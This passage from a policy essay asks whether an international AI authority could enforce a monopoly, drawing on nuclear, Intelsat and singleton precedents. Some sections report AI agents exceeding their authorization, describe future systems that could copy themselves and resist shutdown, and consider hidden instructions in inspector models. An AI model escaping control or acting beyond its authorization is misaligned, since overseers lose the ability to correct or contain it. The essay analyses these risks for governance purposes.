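A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

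Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet diplomats were doing much the same while trying to learn about the American programme. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

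Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for AI, concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The episode supports this conclusion as far as getting states to agree is concerned. It can't show whether the authority would have worked, because no state ever gave it a mine or a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and it inspects facilities that countries continue to own.

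### How the gas centrifuge weakened supply controls

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. The main wartime method was to pump uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Barnard and colleagues described the plants as huge and said they used enormous amounts of power. They thought enrichment plants would probably always be like this, but warned that it was "not a law of nature".

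The gas centrifuge proved the warning right. It spins uranium gas very fast in a cylinder, so the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall and the gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant passes the gas through many in sequence. A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the barrier method needs for the same amount of enrichment. It can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or underground, and it gives off little heat, so foreign governments can't count on finding it by its size or power use.

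Knowledge of the centrifuge also spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Exporting countries had to widen their controls from complete plants to components, special metals and machine tools, many of which have civilian uses. In 1992 the main exporters agreed on a common list of such goods. Intelligence agencies and informants also became more important. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, before the plant had enriched uranium on an industrial scale.

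This is the closest historical parallel to falling training compute, but the electricity requirement fell much more slowly. Even if the whole fiftyfold saving had come in the 20 years to 1965, it would have averaged about 1.2x a year. At r = 3, the compute needed for an AI capability falls fiftyfold in about three and a half years. A treaty authority would therefore have far less time to adapt than the decades governments had with the centrifuge.

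The designs also did not give their buyers an immediate capability. Iran first acquired centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but did not announce its first enriched uranium until 2006. Libya bought equipment but gave up its programme in 2003 without ever having a working plant. Every country also has to make its own fissile material, whereas any number of outsiders can use one published AI model at once.

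### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Most countries still have no bomb, more than 80 years after the first test and decades after the centrifuge made enrichment easier.

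One explanation is that supply controls worked. Libya's failure supports this, as do the delays many other programmes suffered when exporters refused to sell. But Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all have centrifuge plants and no nuclear weapons, so a lack of technology can't be what stops them. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, which would mean restraint matters more than export controls.

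That restraint has several possible explanations. American allies may feel safe enough under American protection, and Washington has pressed some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to end their weapons programs. Most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty may also have made the bomb less respectable, though countries that didn't want one were the most likely to sign. Some governments also feared sanctions or attack. These explanations overlap, and nobody can know how many more countries would have built a bomb if one of these factors had been absent.

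The record somewhat supports Forethought's idea of rewarding countries that stay out of the race. It gives much weaker evidence that companies and private groups would hold back, since alliances and security guarantees don't reassure them. Giving up the bomb also does little harm to a country's ordinary economy, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology, that private companies lead its development, and that the barriers to entry are lower. A country that accepted a low compute threshold would give up useful products as well as a possible weapon.

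### How Intelsat's members limited competition

Intelsat began in 1964 with an interim agreement among the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and run one global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes depended on use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

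The interim agreement ruled out separate regional systems. European governments considered threatening to build a rival anyway, but realised their technology wasn't good enough. They also depended on American rockets. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners didn't use it commercially. This condition strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Withholding chips from outsiders could similarly protect an AI monopoly for years while giving them a reason to build their own chip factories.

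Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

The founders' control loosened before serious competition arrived. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate later, in order to get a quick agreement on favourable terms. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped US votes at 40% and phased out COMSAT's management. It also required members planning a separate international system for public use to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility and possible economic harm, but Intelsat's findings were only recommendations. Domestic satellites began competing with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s.

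### Fibre-optic cables and the decision of 1984

In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest". Private American companies could now apply to compete with Intelsat, which their own government had founded. At first they couldn't connect to the public telephone network, a restriction that protected Intelsat's main business. One of the applicants, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988.

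Technology made this choice more attractive. Early satellites needed ground antennas about 30 metres across, but more powerful ones could serve dishes of a few metres, so a private company could sell directly to broadcasters and businesses. Intelsat could use the same technology, however, and rivals still needed government licences, so the pressure created by better satellites led to competition only because the American decision allowed it.

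Intelsat's rules covered only satellites, so they did not restrict fibre-optic cables. Intelsat's first satellite, launched in 1965, could carry about 240 telephone calls at once, while the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, opened in 1988, could carry around 40,000. According to Forethought, Intelsat lost telephone traffic between fixed points to cables during the 1990s and turned to other services, especially in places without cables. It would probably have lost that traffic even if Reagan had kept the satellite market closed. In the 1960s the American government had pressed the telephone company AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables where either would do, but by the 1980s the government no longer wanted to hold cables back.

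Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Competition had forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, so it had to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the American government's reason for supporting a global public system.

Intelsat shows that states can create an international technology monopoly within a few years and keep most competitors out while the leading member controls a vital input. It doesn't show that such a monopoly could withstand determined efforts to evade the rules, because members eventually permitted competition and competitors didn't have to hide their satellites. Intelsat also gave members free access to its inventions and technical data, which would defeat an AI monopoly. Forethought leaves the control of dangerous technology to future work. A reader commenting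 on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* wrote that preventing diffusion from a multilateral project would be hard, "if not impossible", and suggested that this alone could make such a project undesirable.

Forethought's draft AI treaty copies Intelsat's two-stage design, with an interim agreement first and a permanent one later. Intelsat's second negotiation ended the leading member's majority and made separate systems possible. An AI authority could face demands for the same changes just as falling compute requirements make it easier for its members to leave and build their own AI systems.

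## Using the monopoly's own AI to police rivals

An AI authority might be able to use its own product to enforce its monopoly, which Intelsat could not do with its satellites. AI far more capable than its rivals' models might find hidden projects, protect people against weaker models, or disable a rival's computers. If it did this reliably, the authority would not have to keep lowering the compute threshold, because it could deal with dangerous projects directly. But the authority would need such AI before outsiders became dangerous, and would need to be able to trust it.

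### From the singleton to the AI Nanny

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government or a sufficiently powerful AI could be a singleton. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. With good enough surveillance, it might then stay in power forever.

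A treaty authority would only have to stop others from building dangerous AI. It would not need to control taxation or most other things. Stopping a small company takes far less power than a singleton has, but stopping a government with nuclear weapons might take almost as much.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a reason for wanting such power. He suggests that some future invention may destroy civilization by default, because states today can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. He calls the remedy for the first problem preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. The remedy for the second is strong global governance.

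An AI monopoly would face both small groups with hidden chips and states that refuse to join. AI surveillance would mainly help with the small groups. Bostrom doubts that better domestic surveillance would do much to reduce conflict between states, and thinks it could even make it worse. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of these powers would outweigh their dangers.

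Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed leaving all the policing to an AI. This AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and a large number of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People would use that time to work out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. A later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent such an AI forever.

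Goertzel argues from five premises:

- Nobody can practically halt technological progress.
- Individuals and groups will be able to do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money.
- People will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
- An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future by itself.
- A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

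The falling amount of compute needed for training is a good example of the second premise. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because even a mildly superhuman AI with that much power could do enormous harm if its builders made a mistake.

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined the view that competition between countries would defeat any regulation of AI. Its supporters sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the paper discusses how intelligent software differs from that case. Shulman (2011) added that a small lead in AI research could produce a massive military advantage. This possibility is the best reason to think that an authority's AI could restrain even a major power, but it also gives that power a strong reason to cheat. Shulman expected a treaty on AI to face extra barriers to verification and enforcement.

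### Finding hidden projects and inspecting known ones

To find a hidden project, the authority's AI would have to compare satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, internet traffic and researchers' movements, and pick out a few suspicious sites among many ordinary ones. Current models can read and compare large numbers of documents, but there seems to be no public test of whether they can locate a hidden cluster. Governments can already find large data centres without advanced AI. Small clusters may be hard to find mainly because too little evidence of them is recorded, and better analysis can't make up for missing records. The authority would therefore need more sensors and informants as well as better AI.

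Secret government projects can be hard to find even when they are huge. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true size only from defectors. An AI that examined every suspicious purchase and job advertisement might have noticed the programme earlier. But a government that used AI to do most of the research would need far fewer staff and make far fewer purchases.

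False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose the AI checks a million sites, ten of which contain illegal clusters, and wrongly flags one lawful site in a thousand. Inspectors would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms to find at most ten real violations. That might be manageable in countries that cooperate, but hundreds of mistaken accusations against a rival government could wreck the treaty.

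Inspecting a known site raises a different problem. A state has to be transparent to prove that it is complying with an arms agreement, but this transparency may also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit (political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Lamberth and Scharre 2023). An AI inspector might reduce this problem. It could read all the code and logs in a data centre and answer a single question, such as whether any training run had exceeded the limit. Unlike a human inspector, it could then be erased along with everything it had seen.

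Models in 2026 can already read and write a lot of software, so they have some of the skill an inspector needs. Trust is much harder to achieve. The host government must be sure that the inspector won't leak its secrets, and the authority must be sure that the host hasn't tampered with the inspector or given it false logs. If the authority trained the model, outsiders would suspect that it contained hidden instructions. A public model that both sides could examine might be more acceptable, but then the authority's lead in AI wouldn't help with inspections.

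States have carried out intrusive inspections without AI. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Once developed, secure monitoring devices on chips could reduce how much inspectors need to see.

### Defence, benefits and coercion

The authority might let outsiders have somewhat dangerous models if it could protect everyone against them. In cybersecurity, its AI would have to find and fix security flaws faster than weaker models could exploit them. Hugging Face provided some evidence of this ability in July 2026, when it used an open-weight model to help defend itself. But the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported in October worked because users had not yet received Mozilla's fixes. An authority with superb AI would have the same problem if hospitals and power companies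 took weeks to install its updates.

Biological defence depends even more on physical work, such as testing a vaccine, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people. Some useful government measures don't require advanced AI. Bostrom suggests that states could have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would restrict the materials that users of a dangerous model need, regardless of who had the better AI.

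The authority could also police rivals more peacefully by offering benefits so large that a rival project seems pointless. It would need AI products that outsiders couldn't match, for example in medicine or engineering. Companies already pay for the best models even though cheaper ones exist, which is modest evidence that customers value a lead. States can also offer trade, money and security guarantees without advanced AI, and alliances probably helped keep several countries from building nuclear weapons.

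Better AI would let the authority offer more, but a government that fears military inferiority may not want cures or cheap software as compensation. It may also worry about depending on a supplier that can cut it off. Under Forethought's proposal, a country that loses its good standing loses access to the project's models. More useful models would strengthen this threat and give a suspicious government more reason to build its own.

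Coercion would require AI that can break into well-defended networks and sabotage training runs, or that gives the members' armed forces a decisive advantage. In AISI's tests, current models have carried out parts of attacks on simulated networks that had no active defenders. Reliably disabling a major power's secret data centres would be much harder, and overcoming its nuclear weapons would be harder still. A government might threaten to use those weapons if it thought it was about to lose control of its territory.

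States have sabotaged each other's technology without advanced AI. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. Sabotage of a rival's AI project would have to be much more thorough, because the rival needs to complete only one training run. Forethought's promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing would also rule out secretly sabotaging them, unless the authority first established that they had broken the rules.

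### The policing AI has to come first

Suppose that the clock starts when the authority first reaches the dangerous capability. The authority then needs B years to build a policing AI, V years to verify that it is reliable and D years to deploy it around the world. If outsiders reach the same capability after t years, the plan works only if

B + V + D < t.

Suppose a policing AI takes one year to build, two to verify and one to deploy. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has built or verified anything like it. The four-year total equals the estimated wait for a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s at r = 3, so the authority would have no margin. At r = 20, the authority would be more than two years late. Against a state with 100,000 H100s, or a thief who already has the weights, the policing AI would have to be in place almost from the start.

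Bostrom thinks a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to implement, in addition to the time needed to win political support, but a new danger could emerge with only hours or days of warning. He concludes that the system would have to exist before anyone clearly saw the need for it, though governments might leave most of it switched off.

The policing AI would also have to stay ahead of outsiders after deployment, because they could use their own improving models to hide purchases, disguise network traffic and defend their computers. If the authority paused development, its policing AI would stop improving while outsiders kept getting better at evading it.

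This conflicts with the authority's main purpose. MAGIC would go slowly so that it could prove each system safe before building the next, but every year of caution would also delay the policing AI. *The Closing Window* classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that a successful regime most likely has to prevent the training of such models. A general-purpose AI capable of policing the world would almost certainly meet that definition. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and that would include an authority building it to police rivals.

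Forethought accepts more of this risk. The larger training runs it proposes would speed up AI development at first, but Forethought would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for developers' having more control, including the ability to stop and start. That trade is reasonable if the project does slow down later, but the members might find it hard to stop once they depended on the newest models to watch their rivals.

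A safer option is to build policing tools from models below the dangerous level. The tools could then be ready before the clock started, which would make B negative. Specialised systems for reading satellite images, checking training logs or finding software faults might be enough for much of the detection, inspection and cyberdefence, but they would be far less useful for coercing a major power. The timing condition is therefore easiest to meet for tasks that states can already do much of without advanced AI.

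### Whether automated research would widen the lead

The authority could meet the condition more easily if AI took over its research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI can do all AI research, developers could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The resulting AI would do still better research. The paper estimates that the efficiency of both training and running models doubles about every six months, and that efficiency probably grows faster than the research effort needed to improve it. If so, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and the first systems able to do all the research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

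*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency as

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing methods become 1% better, b is the percentage by which it rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which 1% better methods raise AI's capability. Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so with a fixed number of people and chips, growth would gradually slow down. If AI became twice as useful for research, b would rise to 1 and the total to 1.2, and growth would accelerate. (These numbers only illustrate the formula.)

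The paper's rough calculation suggests the feedback isn't yet strong enough. This doesn't directly contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Both papers note that experiments need chips and could become a bottleneck. Eth and Davidson think more efficient experiments and training runs might overcome that bottleneck.

A shortage of chips for experiments would favour the authority, which would have far more of them than a small outsider. Automated research could also reduce leaks, because fewer people would need to know the newest methods. If the authority kept those methods secret, it might make years of ordinary progress in a few months and have its policing AI ready long before outsiders caught up.

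But faster research also makes each leak more valuable. When efficiency doubles every six months, a thief who steals a year's worth of new methods gains a fourfold increase in efficiency. If research went ten times as fast, a year's worth of methods would yield 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. Even a small cluster might then be enough to train a dangerous model. Eth and Davidson warn that such rapid progress would quickly make compute-based measures outdated for the leading developers. Under a monopoly, the compute threshold for outsiders would also quickly become outdated if the leader's methods leaked.

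Automated research would therefore probably widen the lead at first, as long as the authority had much better security than today's companies. If outsiders obtained the automated researcher, that lead could disappear quickly, although they would still have fewer chips.

Faster AI research might not produce AI that is good at policing rivals, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broader ones that most valuable work requires. An AI could become very good at making training more efficient, a task where it can test its ideas on a computer, without becoming much better at judging whether a foreign government is lying.

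### Whether anyone could trust the policing AI

A policing AI would need access to sensitive networks and perhaps permission to attack some of them. The break-in at Hugging Face shows the danger, because one of the world's leading developers had failed to keep its own agents to what they were authorized to do. If the authority's AI broke into a military network by mistake, the victim might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate.

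In response to an early version of this worry, Goertzel argued that people shouldn't expect a machine to become greedy or power-hungry as a person might. He saw no reason for a system built to pursue certain goals to change them. But he was thinking of AI with explicitly written goals, and he conceded that the problem could be more serious if the designers had little understanding of how their system worked. Today's neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from training, are much closer to systems of that kind.

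LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a stronger objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a much more powerful AI safe. If they are right, people would have to solve those problems before they could safely build a Nanny, so it wouldn't give them more time to do so. Goertzel thought a self-improving AI with stable goals would be far harder to build than a Nanny. He admitted that a Nanny would carry some risk, but defended it as better than the alternatives.

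The authority could reduce the danger by letting AI recommend actions and leaving the decisions to people. This would suit detection and inspection, where officials usually have days or weeks to check the evidence. It would work less well in cyberdefence, where waiting for approval could let an attack succeed. People who relied on the AI for years might also start approving its recommendations without checking them.

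Even an AI confined to giving advice could cause a disaster if it escaped. *The Closing Window* describes possible future systems that could get computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and notes that even these might fail.

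### The surveillance it might require

Bostrom describes an extreme version of preventive policing that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers at monitoring stations respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. At the same price, watching the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would cost under $10 million a year, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

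An AI treaty could begin with much less surveillance, such as tracking chips and interviewing researchers. It would need something like the Panopticon only if ordinary home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models. Encryption might protect secret projects from milder surveillance, and Bostrom listed it as a factor that could make a singleton less likely. But cameras that recorded every screen and keyboard would make encryption useless.

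Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect dictators from rebellion, make people afraid to say anything unusual, and let an intolerant majority impose its views. Leaving it switched off would not remove these dangers, because a later government could turn it on, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As a partial remedy, he suggests requiring several independent groups to give permission before the system operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He thinks this may be technically possible but is unsure whether anyone would achieve it in practice.

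*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that one such person could cause it if the technology is sufficiently destructive. The objection is weaker still when applied to AI, because an outsider could build a dangerous system for profit or self-defence without wanting to hurt anyone. But people with ordinary motives are easier to deter, so sanctions and occasional inspections might be enough for most of them.

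### Power over the members

Whoever directed the policing AI could also use it against the authority's own members. An AI that finds hidden data centres can find journalists' sources and opposition groups, and one that sabotages a rival's computers can sabotage an ally's. A bad singleton would also have no outside competitors to correct it. Bostrom points out that a badly governed country today may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or face reform inspired by better societies elsewhere.

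One of Forethought's main aims is to avoid control by a single country. It argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears losing power to the others and will insist on checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than a single leader is.

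The voting rules offer only limited protection. Deploying a model or setting its basic aims would be a major decision, which would need two thirds of the votes. But if each policing operation counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could direct the AI alone with its 52%. The nine founders together would have about 67%, just enough for major decisions, so they could outvote everyone else if they agreed, and the rest of the world would have to trust them.

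The founders' kill switches would be a stronger check in an emergency. But a member that used its switch would also shut down the system protecting it from dangerous outsiders, so it might tolerate a lot of abuse first. A government planning to seize control would probably try to disable the switches or copy the weights beforehand.

Excluded governments might attack before the policing AI was ready. Forethought says that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. They might threaten an international project that excluded them in the same way, and would have the most reason to follow through just before the project's AI became strong enough to stop them.

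### When attack is easier than defence

A much weaker rival can do terrible damage if the technology favours attackers. North Korea has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but American superiority doesn't protect a city from a missile that gets through. An outsider with an old model might release a new pathogen even if the authority's AI was thousands of times more capable. Bostrom warns that destruction may keep its advantage over defence even after technology has developed as far as it can.

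The authority could reply that it would stop the attack during its preparation, when its intelligence advantage would matter most. It would then have to detect every such project, because missing one could be enough for a catastrophe. The authority could also threaten punishment, which might deter a government but would have little effect on a group willing to die.

### Enforcement by states

States could instead enforce the treaty themselves, with police and courts at home and sanctions or military force abroad. They would not have to wait for a trustworthy policing AI, and the authority could pause without weakening its enforcement. Ordinary police could reach many outsiders. For example, if a company in a member state hid 16 illegal chips, officers with a warrant could seize them once they knew where to look.

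Foreign governments are harder to control. *The Closing Window* argues that they must expect others to detect and respond to violations, in extreme cases with military force. Leaders might be unwilling to make such threats, although the paper suggests that governments worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also act against others. That seems plausible if the violator is a weak state, but much less so if it is a nuclear power.

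Sanctions may be too slow. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and decades of sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. If sanctions took five years to change a government's mind, the compute needed for a given capability would meanwhile fall 243-fold at r = 3. Cutting off chips immediately would help more, especially if the country couldn't make its own.

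Military force is faster, but it needs a physical target that members can find. An air strike could destroy a data centre with 100,000 chips and the power station that supplies it, but it could not destroy copied weights. A few chips in an ordinary office building would be hard to find and hard to hit without killing civilians. If the accusation was wrong, members would have attacked a country that had obeyed the treaty. If the United States or China broke the rules, any strike would risk nuclear war.

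States could therefore enforce a monopoly fairly well against small groups in cooperative countries and against weak governments with large data centres. They would struggle to enforce it against small projects protected by a hostile government and against any large project run by a nuclear power. AI might help with the small projects if it could find them, but using it to coerce a nuclear power could provoke the war the members wanted to avoid.
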